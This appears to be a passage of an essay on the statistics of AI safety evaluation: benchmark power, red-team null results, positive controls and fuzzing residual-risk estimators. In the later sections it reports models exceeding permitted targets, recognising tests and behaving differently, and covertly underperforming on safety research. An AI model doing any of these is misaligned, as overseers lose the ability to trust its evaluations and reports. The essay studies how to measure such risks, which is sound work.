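The right standard depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a regulator starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, those odds have to fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. The last three columns also depend on Kaur's choice of *a*. If "acceptable" meant a system that never fails, the numbers in those columns would roughly halve.

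Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, no clean benchmark can halve the odds when the unsafe failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For a hundredfold reduction, the cut-off is about 1 in 11,000. Below the cut-off, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, falls below it, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

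The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and cheap automated testing could raise it. Independence is harder to achieve, since a program that writes a million prompts may produce many variations on a few ideas. The result also covers only independent trials scored as pass or fail, so it doesn't rule out the rare-failure estimators described earlier, which use a model's weights.

Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts, a clean run carries more evidence than a single observed failure whenever the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 750. Kaur also notes that above about 1 in 375, a single failure counts in favour of the acceptable system. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that points towards danger only when the unsafe rate is between those two values. At an unsafe rate of 1%, for example, the unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable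 one two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either, so it favours the acceptable system by a factor of about 7, compared with 14 for no failures.

### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight published test suites, using the same assumed failure rates for each. The rates ranged from 0.3% to 8% and were anchored to what Kaur calls sparse published estimates. The calculation used only one fact about each suite, its size.

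The audit's main measure was power, the chance of detecting a real difference between two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, power ranges from 14.9% for the smallest suite, XSTest with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, SafetyBench with 2,100. AdvBench's power is 22.6%. To reach the usual target of 80%, an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power.

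Putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for at least a 95% chance of finding a failure in a model that fails on 1% of prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, even the largest suite would find no failure 12% of the time.

These figures measure only the size of the suites, so they can't show whether a suite contains the right prompts to find failures. Some of the suites don't measure harmful answers at all. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The audit is good evidence that current suites are too small for rare failures, since that conclusion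 holds for any plausible choice of rates.

### When the search adapts

An attempt by a skilled red team can be much more informative than one from a fixed benchmark, because the team chooses attempts that are likely to succeed if the system is unsafe. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to such a search by replacing the two failure rates with the probability that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system (*q*₁) and the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system (*q*₀). The likelihood ratio of one unsuccessful campaign is then (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

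If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds of "unsafe" by a factor of 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if *q*₀ is 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15 and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Five such campaigns together cut them by 7.6, which is less than one campaign of the better kind. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone can't tell a reader what a null result is worth. (Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.)

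The formula also limits what one campaign can show. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems misses one in ten, so finding no failure can cut the odds that a system is unsafe by at most a factor of 10, even if the campaign never succeeds against an acceptable system.

All of this treats a whole campaign as one trial, however many linked probes it contains. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting the probes separately. Suppose a team runs five campaigns of 100 probes each and finds no failures. Counting 500 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, while counting five gives an exact 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that another such campaign finds a failure.

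Repeating a campaign can also add less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose the detection rate is 90% because the team always breaks nine out of ten unsafe systems and never breaks the other one, whose weakness lies outside its methods. The first null result is informative, but further null results from the same team do nothing more to rule out the kind of system it always misses. Multiplying by another factor of 9 for each new campaign is valid only if every unsafe system has the same 90% chance of being caught each time. A new team with different methods would usually provide more evidence than another campaign by the same team.

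### Positive controls

To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model that they know has the dangerous ability or behaviour. They run the same campaign against it and count how often they succeed. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate, without which nobody can judge how much evidence the null result provides.

A few runs against the control are not enough to estimate the success rate precisely. If nine campaigns out of ten succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the exact 95% lower bound is 61%. With *q*₀ still 0.1, a null result cuts the odds by a factor of 2.3 at the 61% rate, compared with 9 at the 90% rate. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise the lower bound to 86% and the factor to about 6.5.

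The UK's AI Security Institute had no control when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another model graded the transcripts and flagged some as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of those and found only false alarms. The team found it hard to tune the grader without a confirmed case of sabotage. They describe the outcome as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage in the Opus preview, which seems about right. Testing a model deliberately trained to sabotage research would have shown how often the scenarios and grader catch sabotage.

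An earlier model can sometimes serve as the control. OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Sol's result shows that the test can detect the behaviour. If an unsafe Astra would misbehave as often as Sol did, five independent clean runs would cut the odds that Astra is unsafe by a factor of about 26.

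That assumption is the main weakness of any positive control. A newer model may misbehave in different ways or be better at recognising the test, and a behaviour that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. The acceptable model's rate, *q*₀, is even harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. An evaluator who can only put an upper limit on *q*₀ can use that limit, which will understate the evidence but is safer than overstating it.

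### What software testers learned

Software testers have argued over the same question for decades. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence, of bugs". Much recent work concerns fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) recounts an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no matter how long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can report with any confidence that none exists.

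Böhme proposed estimating the residual risk, which for a campaign that has found no bugs is the probability that the next input reveals one. This probability can be tiny even if bugs exist. He borrowed the Good–Turing estimator from ecologists, who estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. In fuzzing, the "species" are paths through the program's code. If 20 paths were taken exactly once in 100,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000. Böhme counts an undiscovered bug as a new species too, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the residual risk.

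The estimate can be far too high when one input reaches many new pieces of code. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input reaches a new region of the program, and the estimated probability jumps to 10.2, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece of code that no other input reached, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth.

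Adaptive search can cause the opposite and more dangerous error of understating the risk. Most modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which observe what code each input reaches and build new inputs from the most promising ones. Their chance of hitting a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, and an estimate based on all past inputs lags behind. Researchers call this adaptive bias. In Böhme's first tests, on six programs, the estimates improved with more inputs despite the bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understated the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the safety level she thought she had reached.

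Böhme and colleagues proposed estimators that allow for the bias, but how to deal with it in general is still an open question. A similar bias affects estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach at all. One suggested rule for these estimates is to wait until the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice, when the bias is supposed to be small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered plan to test this rule. The plan is to compare greybox fuzzers with random ones, and also to use artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

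The warning about adaptive bias applies directly to AI. A red team that has learned from 500 probes is better at choosing the next one than its record suggests, so a long clean record can understate the chance of a failure on probe 501. In AI, residual risk also depends on who is searching. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats its estimate of that risk as a limit on what an attacker could find with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the assessor's. Barnett and Thiergart similarly require evaluators to outperform attackers. For the same reason, a pass in a betting test shows little when the auditor is weak.

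Code coverage is not a useful measure of how thoroughly a language model has been tested, because the model runs much the same code whatever the prompt. If an evaluator counts only failures as species, a search that finds no failures gives a Good–Turing estimate of zero whatever the true risk, because the estimate depends on the number of species seen exactly once. She would have to use an ordinary upper bound on the failure rate instead, such as the rule of three.

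Once some failures have turned up, however, the method becomes useful again. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use bets like those in the auditing section to bound the chance that the next session contains a *kind* of failure not yet seen. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. They tested the method by sampling from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, and it suggests that new kinds of failure can keep appearing for a long time.

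Li and colleagues avoid adaptive bias by fixing the distribution of interest to be the tasks that users will bring. As the developer discovers more kinds of failure, the chance that a task from that distribution will reveal a new kind can only fall. The developer may sample tasks adaptively, but only if the importance weights are known and bounded, which rules out prompts that red-teamers invent.

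### From test to use

The same estimator can describe different risks depending on who supplies the inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, note that a fuzzer's residual risk reflects how often the fuzzer finds a bug, whereas a user's risk depends on how people use the software. They therefore apply the Good–Turing estimator to reports from beta testers. The resulting estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at or above the true risk in only 53% of samples, so it isn't a confidence bound.

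Beta testers at least resemble later users, but benchmark prompts may not resemble what those users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, though they weren't designed to. It is unknown whether they resemble real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of those requests exists.

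A bound on the failure rate in testing therefore applies to actual use only under an assumption that links the two, such as that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The upper bound of 0.57% from 520 random test cases with no failures would then become 5.7% in use. The assumption could be wrong, but people can at least examine it. If users bring a kind of task that the test leaves out, no multiple is large enough, so the test can't bound the failure rate in use.

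OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring. The episode shows that tests can miss important failures, but not how often they do, because nobody reports the cases in which a clean result holds up.

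Making tests more like real use narrows the gap. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But realism is hardest to achieve for the most dangerous situations. In the UK study, models asked which ordinary coding tasks came from a test did about as well as guessing, but they were better at recognising the sabotage scenarios as tests.

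A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test undermines every method in this field, because all of them infer behaviour in use from behaviour under test. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model that never recognises tests. If the model instead recognises 80% of campaigns as tests and then behaves well, the success rate drops to 18%. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a null result then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.1 instead of 9. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, more tests of that kind add no evidence. A positive control that doesn't recognise tests would not reveal the problem, since the campaign would still succeed against it 90% of the time.

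Evaluators already discount results for this reason. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, found that the model often recognised its tests. In a statement quoted by the news site Transformer, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI later added a similar caution to the model's system card, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. That result shows only that the model can do this when told to, but OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes the model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

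### How to settle the dispute

A blind trial could measure how strongly a null result suggests that a model is safe. One group would prepare 60 models, half with a hidden dangerous behaviour. It would plant the behaviours in several ways, make some of them rare, and train some of the models to behave well when inputs look like a test. Red teams that didn't know which models were which would first state how far a null result should shift the odds that a model has such a behaviour, then run one campaign on each model.

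If the campaigns succeed against 90% of the unsafe models and 10% of the acceptable ones, about three unsafe models and 27 acceptable ones will pass, so about 10% of the passing models will be unsafe. If the rates are 90% and 85%, three unsafe models and four or five acceptable ones will pass, and about 40% of them will be unsafe. The trial would also show whether second and third campaigns by the same team add as much as the formula predicts, or whether the same few models pass every time.

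Sceptics could fairly object that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Answering them would require a track record. Developers would file each null result when they obtained it, with the search procedure, the number of independent trials and the search's success rate at finding planted behaviours, which serve as its positive control. Researchers would later search the same model versions with better methods and collect failures reported from use. If this later work overturned few null results from searches that did well on their positive controls, but many from searches that did badly, sceptics would have good reason to start counting null results from the successful searches as evidence of safety. If it overturned both equally often, performance on positive controls would not help evaluators judge which null results to trust.

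Developers don't currently publish enough information to assemble such a record. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.
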